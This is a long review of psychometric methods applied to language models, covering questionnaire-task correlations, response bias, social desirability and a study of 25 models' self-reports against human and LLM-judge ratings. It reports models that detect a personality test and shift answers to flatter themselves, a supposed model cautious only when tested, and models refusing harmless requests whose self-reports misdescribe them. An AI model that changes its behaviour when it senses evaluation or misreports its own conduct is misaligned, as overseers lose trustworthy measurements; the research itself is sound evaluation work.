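The questionnaires barely correlate with the tasks, but the tasks also barely correlate with each other. Someone who takes risks in one task is hardly more likely than anyone else to take them in another. The correlation of .06 is therefore weak evidence against the questionnaires, because a questionnaire could hardly correlate well with tasks that are almost unrelated to each other.

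Random error explains only a small part of the low correlation between questionnaire and task scores. When 109 participants repeated the battery six months later, their questionnaire scores correlated with their earlier ones at .68 on average, and their task scores at .46. Correcting the .06 correlation for these reliabilities raises it only to .11. Frey and colleagues also corrected the correlations one by one, and the gap between questionnaires and tasks remained.

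Frey and colleagues conclude that questionnaires measure a general willingness to take risks better than tasks do. A factor common to the whole battery explained a substantial part of the variation in many questionnaire scores and reported activities, but almost none in the tasks. It was also very stable, with a correlation of .85 over six months. However, the reported activities are self-reports too, so a shared response bias could help explain why they agree better with the questionnaires than with the tasks. Frey and colleagues respond by citing a meta-analysis of impulsivity in which informants' reports correlated at about .5 with self-reports and about .1 with tasks. This is better evidence, though informants may partly repeat what people have told them about themselves.

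*Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that a behavioral task did worse than questionnaires among French students in low-income schools. Teachers' reports, which researchers had considered the worst method, correlated most strongly with the students' behavior and school results. Connelly and Ones likewise found that observers' ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did.

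Questionnaires and tasks also agree weakly on traits other than risk preference. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) reports average correlations of 0 to .20 for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. It offers two explanations, that many tasks have poor reliability and that the two methods require different things of people.

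A questionnaire asks people to recall many everyday situations, while a task records their responses to unusual stimuli in one controlled situation. Tasks also tend to measure what people can do at their best, whereas questionnaires tend to measure what they usually do. Dang and colleagues cite a study in which narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism were strongly related to self-reported empathy but unrelated to performance on highly reliable empathy tasks. People high in these traits may be able to read others' feelings without being inclined to care about them, in which case both measures could be accurate and still disagree. A language model that can behave cautiously when a test calls for it, but usually doesn't, would produce the same pattern.

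### Why a robust task can be unreliable

Many laboratory tasks come from experiments designed to show that nearly everyone reacts in the same way. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox* why such tasks are poor measures of differences between people. The less people truly differ, the lower a task's reliability, even if the measurement error stays the same.

Suppose conflicting information slows people by 80 milliseconds on average, true differences between people have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 15. In a sample of 50 people, the average slowdown would be about 31 times its standard error, so the experiment would almost always replicate. But true differences would account for only 10² / (10² + 15²) of the variance in scores, a reliability of .31. If the true differences had a standard deviation of 40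 milliseconds, the average slowdown would be only about 13 times its standard error, but the reliability would rise to .88.

Hedge and colleagues had students complete seven well-known tasks twice, three weeks apart. The reliability of the main scores ranged from 0 to .82, compared with .70 to .91 for the scales of an impulsivity questionnaire. In the flanker task, participants report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. In the first group of students, reaction times had a reliability of .74 when the surrounding arrows matched and .66 when they conflicted. The difference between the two reaction times, which is the score researchers care about, had a reliability of .40. People who are slow in one condition are usually slow in the other, so subtracting one time from the other removes much of the variation between people but leaves the measurement error.

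Poor reliability also shrinks the standardized difference between groups, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out. Better task design can improve reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports reliable individual differences in fewer than 100 trials per task, using tasks modified to make people process the conflicting information.

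A safety test that nearly every language model passes would have the same weakness as the flanker task. It could show convincingly that models refuse dangerous requests but be useless for ranking them by caution, so a low correlation with self-reported caution would not be surprising.

### Single acts and averages

Even a well-designed task records only a little behavior. *The Person-Situation Debate* (W. W. Norton), citing Seymour Epstein (1979), explains that a person's average behavior is easier to predict than any single act. Someone may be unusually assertive on Monday because of an argument and unusually quiet on Tuesday because of a headache, but these variations tend to cancel out over many occasions. A trait word such as "shy" usually describes this average, so a single act is a poor test of whether it fits.

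The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k acts, where ρ is the correlation between two single acts:

reliability of the average = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Suppose any two cautious acts correlate at .20, and a caution questionnaire also correlates at .20 with each act. The questionnaire then correlates with the average of k such acts at .20 × √(k / [1 + (k − 1) × .20]).

| Number of acts | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the questionnaire |
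|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 20 | .83 | .41 |
| 50 | .93 | .43 |

The questionnaire is equally good in every row, so its correlation with behavior doubles between the first row and the third only because the measure of behavior improves. Measuring more acts adds little, since the correlation can't exceed .20 / √.20, or .45.

The same reasoning applies to the risk battery. With all measures weighted equally, the average of the 22 questionnaire scores would correlate at about .29 with the average of the nine task scores, compared with .06 for single measures. This is a rough estimate from the average correlations, but it suggests that the tasks and questionnaires have something in common that is barely visible when single measures are compared.

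Averaging also makes observers' ratings more reliable. Connelly and Ones calculate that reaching a reliability of .80 takes five observers if the agreement between two observers is .45, and ten if it is .30. For the strangers who read text, whose agreement was .09 for emotional stability and .23 for extraversion, the same calculation gives 41 and 14 observers.

The formula assumes that the acts have only the trait in common. Thirty answers to the same prompt give a precise estimate of how a language model handles that prompt, but researchers need many different prompts to average out the peculiarities of each one.

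Averaging also doesn't turn a measure of changes within a person into a measure of differences between people. Dang and colleagues describe a study in which a person's momentary performance on an impulse-control task predicted how much that person snacked in the next hour, but differences between people's performance did not predict who snacked more.

### How much of a score comes from the method

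In *Estimating Trait, Method, and Error Variance*, Cote and Buckley (1987) fitted factor models to 70 multitrait-multimethod data sets. On average, they attributed about 42 percent of the variance in a score to the trait, 26 percent to the method and 32 percent to random error. With these shares, two measures of the same trait would correlate at .42 if their methods were unrelated, which is close to the correlations between self-ratings and ratings by friends and relatives. Two measures of unrelated traits would correlate at .26 if they used the same method.

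Later researchers disputed how much this distorts correlations. Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Method Effects, Measurement Error, and Substantive Conclusions*, put the method share at about 18 percent. They also argued that the shared method raises correlations by roughly as much as random error lowers them, so correlations between questionnaires may be about right.

Whether the two effects cancel depends on the true correlation between the traits. With Cote and Buckley's shares, the observed correlation within one method is .42 times the true correlation, plus .26. The effects cancel when the true correlation is .45, since the observed one is then also .45. If the true correlation is 0, the observed one is .26, and if it is .80, the observed one is about .60. With a lower method share of 18 percent, the effects cancel at a true correlation of about .31. The cancellation does little to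 help tests of discriminant validity, because unrelated traits would still appear to be related.

The shares also vary widely between instruments. The risk tasks have an average correlation of .08, so a common trait can account for only about 8 percent of their variance, far below the average of 42 percent. Some of the variance that a factor model assigns to the method may also be useful information. A spouse and a colleague see different behavior, so their disagreement can partly reflect real differences between how someone acts at home and at work.

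### What to expect from each pair of methods

These are typical correlations for a single measure or observer of each kind, uncorrected for unreliability.

| Pair of methods | Typical correlation in people |
|---|---|
| Self-report and a friend or relative | .3 to .5 |
| Self-report and a stranger | .1 to .2 |
| Self-report and a behavioral task | 0 to .2 |
| Observer and a behavioral task | about .1 (for impulsivity) |
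| Two behavioral tasks | about .1 (for risk-taking) |

Studies of language models often average over more raters and more behavior than this, so they should meet a higher standard. When a large panel of raters reads samples of text, a fair expectation is a correlation of about .2 to .4 between self-reports and ratings, since the corrected correlations for strangers run from .22 to .43. When a questionnaire is compared with average behavior over many varied prompts, the calculations for caution and for the risk battery suggest .3 to .4, although neither is based on directly observing people's everyday behavior. Questions about one specific act can produce higher correlations, because people's stated intentions predict the matching behavior better than broad trait scores do.

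Both ranges assume that models differ from one another on the trait as much as people do. If developers train all their assistants to be agreeable, the models may differ so little that even good measures of agreeableness correlate weakly. Where models differ widely, a correlation of .15 between a questionnaire and a single task would be ordinary by human standards, but .15 between a questionnaire and an average over hundreds of varied prompts would be low.

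## Response bias in questionnaires and choice tasks

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested whether trait differences explain why 56 language models score differently on the same questionnaires, and found that response bias accounts for most of the differences. Some models lean toward the high end of a rating scale and others toward the low end, whatever the item says. This bias can raise the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, and it leaves little in the scores that could match observers' ratings or behavior.

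### Splitting answers into trait and bias

Meyer and colleagues write a respondent's answer to an item as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level on that scale, and b is the respondent's bias. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item, so the expected answer is θ + b, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, so the expected answer is 2m − θ + b. A higher trait level therefore raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a higher b raises both.

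Let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any rescoring. With enough items the noise nearly cancels out, and adding and subtracting the two averages gives

trait estimate = m + (F − R)/2

bias estimate = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model's answers to an agreeableness questionnaire, on an agreement scale from 1 to 5, average 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed items. The model rates items that describe it as cold almost as high as items that describe it as kind. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, which is close to neutral. Its bias estimate is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0, half the largest possible value.

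This model would score 4.2 on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, 2.2 (6 − 3.8) on one with only reverse-keyed items, and 3.7 on one with a quarter of its items reverse-keyed. A researcher could make the model look agreeable or disagreeable just by choosing how many items to reverse-key.

The same two averages show how much of the difference between respondents comes from bias. If trait and bias are unrelated, both F and R have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b², where σ_θ² is the variance of the trait and σ_b² the variance of the bias. Their covariance is σ_b² − σ_θ², because the bias enters both averages with the same sign and the trait with opposite signs. The correlation between F and R across respondents is therefore

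ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

and rearranging gives

bias share = σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ)/2

If respondents differ only in the trait, ρ is −1 and the bias share is 0. If trait and bias vary equally, ρ is 0 and the share is one half. This is a simple version of the additive model of trait and method variance. It works with a single questionnaire because the researcher knows whether a higher level of the trait should raise or lower each answer.

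### What distinguishes 56 models on a personality questionnaire

Meyer and colleagues gave each model the 300-item IPIP-NEO, a Big Five inventory in which 40 to 60 percent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken it. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and ten were proprietary. The researchers presented each item in a fresh conversation and told the model to reply with one of the allowed answers and nothing else. The table shows the correlations between the averages for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

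| Trait | 56 models | 95 percent interval | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.58 to +.83 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.45 to +.77 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.69 to +.88 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.42 to +.75 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.51 to +.80 | −.82 |

People who agree that they worry a lot usually disagree that they stay calm. Among models, those that agree more with one of these statements also tend to agree more with the other. By the formula, bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the systematic differences between models and 9 to 16 percent of those between people.

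Five of the models gave the same answer to every item. Without them, the correlations fall to between +.55 and +.74, which still implies bias shares of roughly 78 to 87 percent. The correlations changed by no more than .08 when Meyer and colleagues kept only the reverse-keyed items without negation, so the pattern doesn't seem to come mainly from models overlooking the "not" in items like "I do not worry" and answering them as if they were forward-keyed.

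Many of the 56 models are different sizes of the same model family, so the intervals are probably too narrow. But even if the 56 models provided only as much information as 28 unrelated ones, the interval around the lowest correlation, .61, would run from about .31 to .80, and the human values are far outside that range.

### Why biased answers look reliable

Researchers often judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency, which is how strongly answers to its items correlate with one another after reverse-keyed items are reverse-scored. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and the average correlation between them. A common minimum for an acceptable alpha is .70.

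Rescoring a reverse-keyed item restores the sign of the trait but flips the sign of the bias. The covariance between two items is therefore σ_θ² + σ_b² (trait variance plus bias variance) if they have the same keying, and σ_θ² − σ_b² if they have opposite keying. The more evenly a questionnaire mixes the two kinds of item, the more the bias cancels out.

The next table applies this to a 20-item questionnaire with invented variances. In the biased group, the trait accounts for 5 percent of the variance in an answer, bias for 55 percent and noise for 40 percent. In the unbiased group, the figures are 25, 5 and 70 percent. Each cell shows the average correlation between items, then alpha.

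| Reverse-keyed items | Biased group | Mostly unbiased group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | .60; .97 | .30; .90 |
| 5 of 20 | .17; .80 | .26; .88 |
| 10 of 20 | .02; .30 | .25; .87 |

When no items are reverse-keyed, the biased group's answers look more reliable than the other group's, although they contain a fifth as much trait variance. Even with five reverse-keyed items, alpha is .80, which would satisfy most researchers.

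Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern across 29 instruments (scales or tasks that each measure one trait or facet). Five were the Big Five scales, and 24 came from the battery of risk measures that Frey and colleagues had given to 1,507 people. Instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had lower average correlations between items (r = −.95). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation was .61 and alpha ranged from .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was about zero.

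In people, the correlation between keying and consistency was only −.41. Their answers were less consistent than the models' on the one-sided instruments but remained consistent on the balanced ones, where the models' did not. The difference on the balanced instruments is the more important evidence against a trait in the models' answers, because a strong trait would keep the items correlated after the bias canceled out.

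The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95 in all ten conditions that Meyer and colleagues tested. They varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether the options ran in the usual order, and whether they recorded the model's chosen answer or the probabilities it assigned to each answer. Splitting the models by size hardly changed the correlation.

### Choice tasks

A model can have a response bias even when it chooses between options instead of rating itself. In a risk-taking task, for example, it might prefer whichever option is labeled "B". If B is always the riskier gamble, the model will appear to seek risk consistently. Labeling the riskier gamble "A" in half of the problems serves the same purpose as reverse-keyed items, because a model that actually prefers risk will then choose A in those problems and B in the rest.

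Meyer and colleagues report that the choice tasks fit the same downward trend as the questionnaires, with an alpha of −.52 on one task. Alpha is negative when items correlate negatively on average, which happens on a balanced instrument if there is bias but almost no trait variance. On such an instrument, a model that always picks B scores as risk-seeking on half the problems and risk-averse on the other half.

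The evidence on choice tasks is narrower than the evidence on questionnaires, since 26 of the 29 instruments in the main analysis are questionnaire scales. The other three are tasks that involve choices between monetary gambles. In one of them, the position of the riggier gamble also depends on whether the problem is about gains or losses, so a model that avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses, as many people do, would look exactly like a model that preferred one label. The balloon task and two others that depend on earlier choices were used only in a separate analysis, in which each model continued from the recorded choices of human participants.

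These tasks therefore show that choice data need balanced labels as much as questionnaires need balanced items. They are weak evidence about behavior that does not involve picking from labeled options, such as refusing a request or writing a long answer.

### The direction of the bias

The best-known response bias in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements. Meyer and colleagues found that some language models leaned toward answers above the neutral point and others toward answers below it, although training to be helpful might be expected to make them all acquiesce. Each model's bias was fairly stable, so it was not noise, but the researchers leave its cause open.

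Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for acquiescence by asking the same questions about legal texts in several forms. A neutral form offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Another asked a yes-or-no question about the first option ("Is this clause valid?"), and another asked whether the model disagreed that the clause was valid. In English, the models answered "no" to the yes-or-no question 31 to 203 percent more often than they chose the equivalent option, such as "void", in the neutral form, which is the opposite of acquiescence.

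Braun concludes that the models favor the word "no", whatever it means, but the answers to the "disagree" questions do not fit this conclusion well. Answering "no" to these questions means choosing the first option, yet Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often models picked the second option in the neutral version. All five models answered "no" less often than they chose the first option in the neutral version. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version but answered "no" to only 1,476 of the "disagree" questions. These counts fit a tendency to reject the proposition better than a preference for the word "no". In German and Polish, Braun found no consistent direction of bias.

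The format of the answer scale also affects scores. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models a Big Five inventory using three prompts from earlier studies. One labeled the options with letters, one labeled them with numbers, and one only asked for a number from 1 to 5. The prompts gave significantly different scores for the same model on most traits, and so did reversing the order of the options. A preference for a label or position would explain this. For example, a model that tends to answer "5" looks extraverted when 5 means "agree" and introverted when the scale is reversed.

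Reversing the scale for half of a questionnaire's items might remove the effect of such a preference on the score. Reversing it for every item does not, because the preference still shifts all the item scores in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing half as an easier alternative to writing new items, but they have not tested it.

### How far the finding reaches

Most of the evidence comes from small and medium-sized open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between model size and the amount of bias ranged from −.14 to −.25, depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant.

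The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok available in spring 2026, did better. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and was between those levels on neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues add that both groups of models show more bias than a profile averaged across people, which removes individuals' random errors. This comparison favors people, because averaging also cancels out biases that run in opposite directions.

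The forward-reverse correlations were weaker in the proprietary group than in the open models, but still positive. However, ten models are too few to determine how much bias matters for the differences between leading assistants, since even a correlation of .40 would have a 95 percent interval from about −.31 to .82. The figure of 81 to 90 percent should therefore not be applied to a comparison of, say, Claude with GPT.

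Each model also counts as one respondent and answers at temperature zero, so it always gives its most probable answer. If a model assigns 51 percent probability to "4" and 49 percent to "3", its recorded answer is always 4, which could exaggerate small preferences. The conditions based on answer probabilities make this an unlikely explanation for the main result. The study also measures models only in their default state, so it does not show whether persona prompts would produce real trait differences within one model.

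A bias share describes differences between models' scores on these instruments, so it also depends on how much the trait itself varies between models. If developers trained every assistant to be equally agreeable, the trait variance would be near zero and the bias share near 100 percent, even if all the models were truly agreeable.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, found evidence that models differ in more than their biases. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how pleasant, masculine or concrete each word is. They split each rating into the word's average across models, the model's general bias, noise, and a remainder specific to that model and word. The remainder accounted for 16.9 percent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 percent for pleasantness to 34.0 percent for gender associations. A model's own deviations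 on the other properties also predicted its deviations on a given property better than other models' deviations did.

So these models respond differently to content, even after Kriegmair and Wulff remove any general tendency toward high or low ratings. But an unusually feminine rating for "bridge" is not a description of the model's own behavior, and all the data come from one method. Kriegmair and Wulff do not settle whether the deviations predict behavior.

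### Social desirability

The decomposition removes only biases that don't depend on an item's content, so it leaves in social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Suppose the model with averages of 4.2 and 3.8 detects that it is taking a personality test and shifts half a point in the flattering direction on every item. It then averages 4.7 on the statements about kindness and 3.3 on those about coldness. Its bias estimate is still 1.0, but its trait estimate rises from 3.2 to 3.7. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model counts desirability as trait variance. Part of the 10 to 19 percent of systematic variance that they attribute to traits is therefore desirability, so the share that reflects actual tendencies could be smaller.

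Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) had already documented such a shift in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes. When GPT-4 saw 20 items at a time instead of one, its scores on all five traits moved in the desirable direction, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average. Conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20, and neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02.

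Salecha and colleagues attribute this to the models recognizing the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five items with more than 90 percent accuracy. Even when the prompt contained a single item, telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once.

To separate desirability from acquiescence, they reworded the items to make one version with every item forward-keyed and another with every item reverse-keyed. Scores shifted by 1.15 standard deviations in the forward-keyed version and 0.54 in the reverse-keyed version. Pure acquiescence would have moved the scores in opposite directions. Averaging the two shifts cancels acquiescence, as in the trait estimate, and leaves about 0.85 standard deviations. This figure is rough because the reverse-keyed version relied on negations, which may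 have affected the answers in other ways.

The size of the shift when prompts went from one item to ten also differed between models, from 0.18 human standard deviations in Llama 2 to 1.06 in GPT-4. Models with larger shifts get higher scores on the four desirable traits and lower scores on neuroticism, which makes separate traits correlate. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, though newer models still describe themselves favorably. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scores 4.69 on conscientiousness and 2.11 on neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.55 and 3.04. Its extraversion score of 3.10 is close to the human 3.18. We cannot tell from these averages alone whether GPT-5's answers are inflated or describe a character that its developers trained.

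In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and asked each persona to answer honestly, then to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress had a consistently large effect on ordinary rating scales. The effect was much smaller when the model had to choose which of two statements described it better, where the statements covered different traits but were about equally desirable. The paired format still recovered most of the information about the assigned profiles.

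Pairing gives a model no obviously flattering option, but the model may still prefer the left or right statement, so the positions also need balancing. The experiment shows how much models can distort their answers when told to, which may differ from how much they do so by default.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

If desirability affects many traits at once, its effect should appear across questionnaires on very different subjects. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, anxiety, empathy, political attitudes and well-being. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of questionnaire scores that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance. With 50 models and 45 unrelated scores, it would account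 for about 8 percent by chance alone.

Plisiecki and colleagues used three kinds of evidence to interpret the component. An analysis of item wording linked it to bodily symptoms and emotional distress, though the fit was weak. They also asked the models to answer as a typical human, which reduced disagreement between models by about 61 percent on average. A score based on the items where disagreement fell had a correlation of .864 with the component. Some of this correlation is built in because the score and the component both use the same original answers.

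Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. Items that attributed more inner life to the respondent correlated more positively with the component (a standardized coefficient of .23), and more desirable items correlated more negatively (−.41). Models with higher scores are more likely to endorse items about feelings and sensations, including unflattering ones, while models with lower scores tend to reject them and describe themselves favorably. GPT-5.4-Pro is at the low extreme with −10.34, but GPT-5.4, from the same developer, scores 1.42, so the component doesn't simply reflect differences between developers.

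This interpretation is only partial, because all six ratings together explain 22.1 percent of the differences in how strongly items relate to the component. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations also come from a single questionnaire, the BIS/BAS. In its standard form, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the models saw that version, agreement with those items was recorded as a low number, so the signs of their correlations would be misleading. That would also suggest the component reflects agreement with statements about human life more than a preference for high numbers.

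The 47.1 percent figure also needs careful interpretation because of how Plisiecki and colleagues scored the questionnaires. Instead of using each questionnaire's own scoring key, they ran a factor analysis of the models' answers to it and weighted its items by the first factor, whatever that factor represented. If models differ mainly in their willingness to claim feelings, the first factor of an anxiety questionnaire will reflect that willingness, and the first factor of a mindfulness questionnaire may too. A second analysis of those scores will then find a strong common component, even if conventional scores would have correlated less. The signs of the factors are also arbitrary, so a high score on the anxiety factor could mean little anxiety.

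The weights for some factors come from only a few models, because a model had to answer every item to be included. Nine of the 50 models answered every item on a standard anxiety inventory. Only two did on a coping questionnaire, and the other 48 were given a neutral substitute score. One unreliable questionnaire in 45 can't create a component of this size, but the exact percentage depends on such choices.

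Meyer and colleagues estimate how much of the variation on a given trait comes from answering without regard to content. Plisiecki and colleagues estimate how much of the variation in 45 summary scores is common to all of them, and this shared component depends at least partly on content. If a model denies both anxiety and calm because it claims no inner life, the forward-reverse method counts the answers as response bias. If it denies anxiety and claims calm because calm is desirable, the method counts them as trait. The 81 to 90 percent and the 47.1 percent therefore overlap to an unknown degree, so adding or subtracting them would make no sense.

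The samples also differ. Plisiecki and colleagues tested many large commercial models, and Meyer and colleagues found less bias toward one end of the scale in such models. Reactions to content, such as self-presentation and claims about experience, may explain more of the differences between those models.

### Effects on the rest of the matrix

A response bias raises the correlation between two measures only if it affects both. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable within one inventory or one type of instrument than between questionnaires and tasks. A model that leans toward "agree" on rating scales does not necessarily lean toward option B in a choice between gambles.

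In the equation for the correlation between two scores, ψ is the correlation between the two methods. Suppose the trait accounts for 10 percent of the variance in every score, bias for 60 percent and noise for the rest, and the traits are unrelated. Suppose also that the bias correlates at .9 between two questionnaires but at only .2 between a questionnaire and a task. The middle column of the table shows the results when all items and options are keyed in the same direction. The last column shows the results when balanced keying removes the bias from every score, leaving the trait with a quarter of the remaining variance.

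| Entry | One-sided keying | Balanced keying |
|---|---|---|
| Different traits, two questionnaires | .54 | 0 |
| Same trait, questionnaire and task | .22 | .25 |
| Different traits, questionnaire and task | .12 | 0 |

Response bias adds .54 to the correlation between two questionnaires but only .12 to the correlation between a questionnaire and a task. With one-sided keying, two unrelated traits measured by questionnaire therefore appear much more closely related than a questionnaire and a task that measure the same trait. The same-trait correlation is .22 with one-sided keying, and more than half of that comes from bias. Balancing the keying hardly changes this correlation, but all of it then comes from the trait.

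The bias can also reduce agreement. If high answers on the questionnaire indicate risk-taking but the riskier gamble always has the label that the model tends to avoid, the .12 becomes −.12 and the same-trait correlation falls to −.02. The placement of the options could then lead a researcher to conclude that self-report and behavior are unrelated.

Social desirability and differences in what models claim about their inner life can make questionnaires on different traits correlate, even when every scale has equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. Contreras's questionnaire for language models includes reverse-keyed items, and it avoids some of the problems with statements about feelings and parties by asking about habits such as the length of answers. Raters who read the models' answers can judge whether its scores describe those habits correctly.

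## Self-report, human raters and LLM judges compared across 25 models

In a June 2026 preprint, Contreras measured the same five traits in 25 language models using a questionnaire, human ratings and LLM judges' ratings. This is the closest any study has come to a full between-model matrix. The human raters and LLM judges largely agreed about the models, with an average correlation of .51. The models' self-reports correlated at only .09 with the human ratings and .13 with the judges' ratings. But the questionnaire has weaknesses, so these low correlations aren't enough to conclude that models are bad at describing what they do.

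### The questionnaire and the rated answers

Contreras wanted to know whether personality questionnaires fail with language models because they ask about human traits. The study therefore uses 300 new items about things models do, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, refusing harmless requests, hedging and apologizing. For 240 items, the model rates a statement from 1 to 5, and about half of these statements are reverse-keyed. The other 60 items are scenarios with four possible responses. The statements avoid feelings, comparisons with other models and words like "always". The study tested 25 models from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times in separate conversations.

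A factor analysis sorted the 240 statements into five groups, and Contreras kept the 100 that clearly belonged to one of them. Choosing five was partly a judgment call, because the preregistered rule gave 19 factors, many of them small and hard to interpret, while the five-factor solution replicated best between the first 15 and last 15 runs.

| Trait | Statements kept | What raters judged about each answer |
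|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | It fits the user's situation and isn't generic |
| Deference | 26 | It defers to the user and doesn't offer its own judgment |
| Boldness | 10 | It takes an original approach, not a conventional one |
| Guardedness | 16 | It holds back from fully engaging with the request |
| Verbosity | 19 | It gives more information than the user asked for |

To record behavior, Contreras collected five answers from each model to each of 20 prompts, 2,500 in all. The prompts resemble ordinary requests. One user asks when the Roman Empire fell, another wants comments on a plan to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes, and a third needs a thriller scene in which the hero gets a fake driver's license.

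A total of 151 people rated 300 of the answers, nearly all of which received at least two ratings. Contreras also had three LLM judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) score the full set of 2,500 answers, except that no judge rated a model from its own developer. People and judges scored the same five statements, each randomly shown in a forward or reversed wording. A script also measured features of the text, including word count, formatting density, exclamation marks, disclaimers and offers of further help.

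### Agreement on each trait

The table shows how well the self-reports agree with the human ratings, and how well the human ratings agree with the judges' ratings of the same 300 answers.

| Trait | Self-report and humans | Humans and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .62 |
| Deference | −.10 | .38 |
| Boldness | .10 | .57 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .78 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .58 |

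The .58 is slightly inflated because Contreras chose the 300 answers to cover the full range of the judges' scores. Human-judge agreement averages .51 when the judges' ratings of all 2,500 answers are used. Either figure shows that the human ratings contain information about the models, since random ratings could not agree this well with independent ratings.

Self-reports and judges correlate at .53 on responsiveness. The other four correlations are close to zero, with an average of about .03.

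In people, self-reports should correlate at roughly .2 to .4 with the averaged ratings of strangers who read samples of text. For the models, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings is at the top of that range for verbosity, but the average over all five traits is below it, with a 95 percent interval from −.07 to .18. The interval for each individual trait includes zero, so the average is better evidence than any single trait's correlation.

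An early version of the preprint reported an average of −.01. Contreras later found that some items had not been reverse-scored, and correcting this changed several results, including those for guardedness and responsiveness.

Noise in the human ratings could hide real agreement, so Contreras estimated the reliability of the ratings by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves and comparing them. The ceiling in the table is the highest correlation that the reliabilities of the two measures normally allow, and the last column gives the correlation corrected for attenuation.

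| Trait | Reliability of human ratings | Ceiling | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .47 | .68 | .18 | .26 |
| Deference | .31 | .55 | −.10 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .50 | .70 | .10 | .14 |
| Guardedness | .62 | .78 | −.14 | −.18 |
| Verbosity | .31 | .56 | .40 | .71 |

The first four correlations are far below their ceilings, so unreliable ratings are not the main reason they are low. Verbosity's correlation of .40 is most of the way to its ceiling, although the corrected value of .71 is very uncertain.

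### Guardedness and verbosity

Guardedness provides the strongest evidence against the self-reports. Its human ratings are the most reliable of any trait, and the LLM judges agree on it most closely, both with people and with one another, but the self-reports don't match those ratings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's self-reports place it about two standard deviations below the average model in guardedness, while people rate it slightly above average.

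The correlation between self-report and human ratings is .35 instead of −.14 on the four prompts meant to bring out guardedness. The questionnaire may predict caution only when a request gives a reason for it, just as people's traits show more clearly in some situations than in others. But the .35 is based on about seven ratings per model, its interval runs from −.05 to .62, and it is one of five such tests. The result justifies repeating the study with many more borderline requests.

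Self-reports do best on verbosity. Contreras also ranked the models separately on each of the 20 prompts, and self-reported verbosity correlated positively with the human ratings on 13 of them, with an average correlation of .22. No other trait showed a reliable positive relation in this analysis.

But self-reported verbosity correlates at only .12 with the number of words in a model's answers. It correlates at .26 with disclaimers and .35 with offers of further help. Of these two correlations, only the one with offers of help has an interval that excludes zero, and its lower bound is .01.

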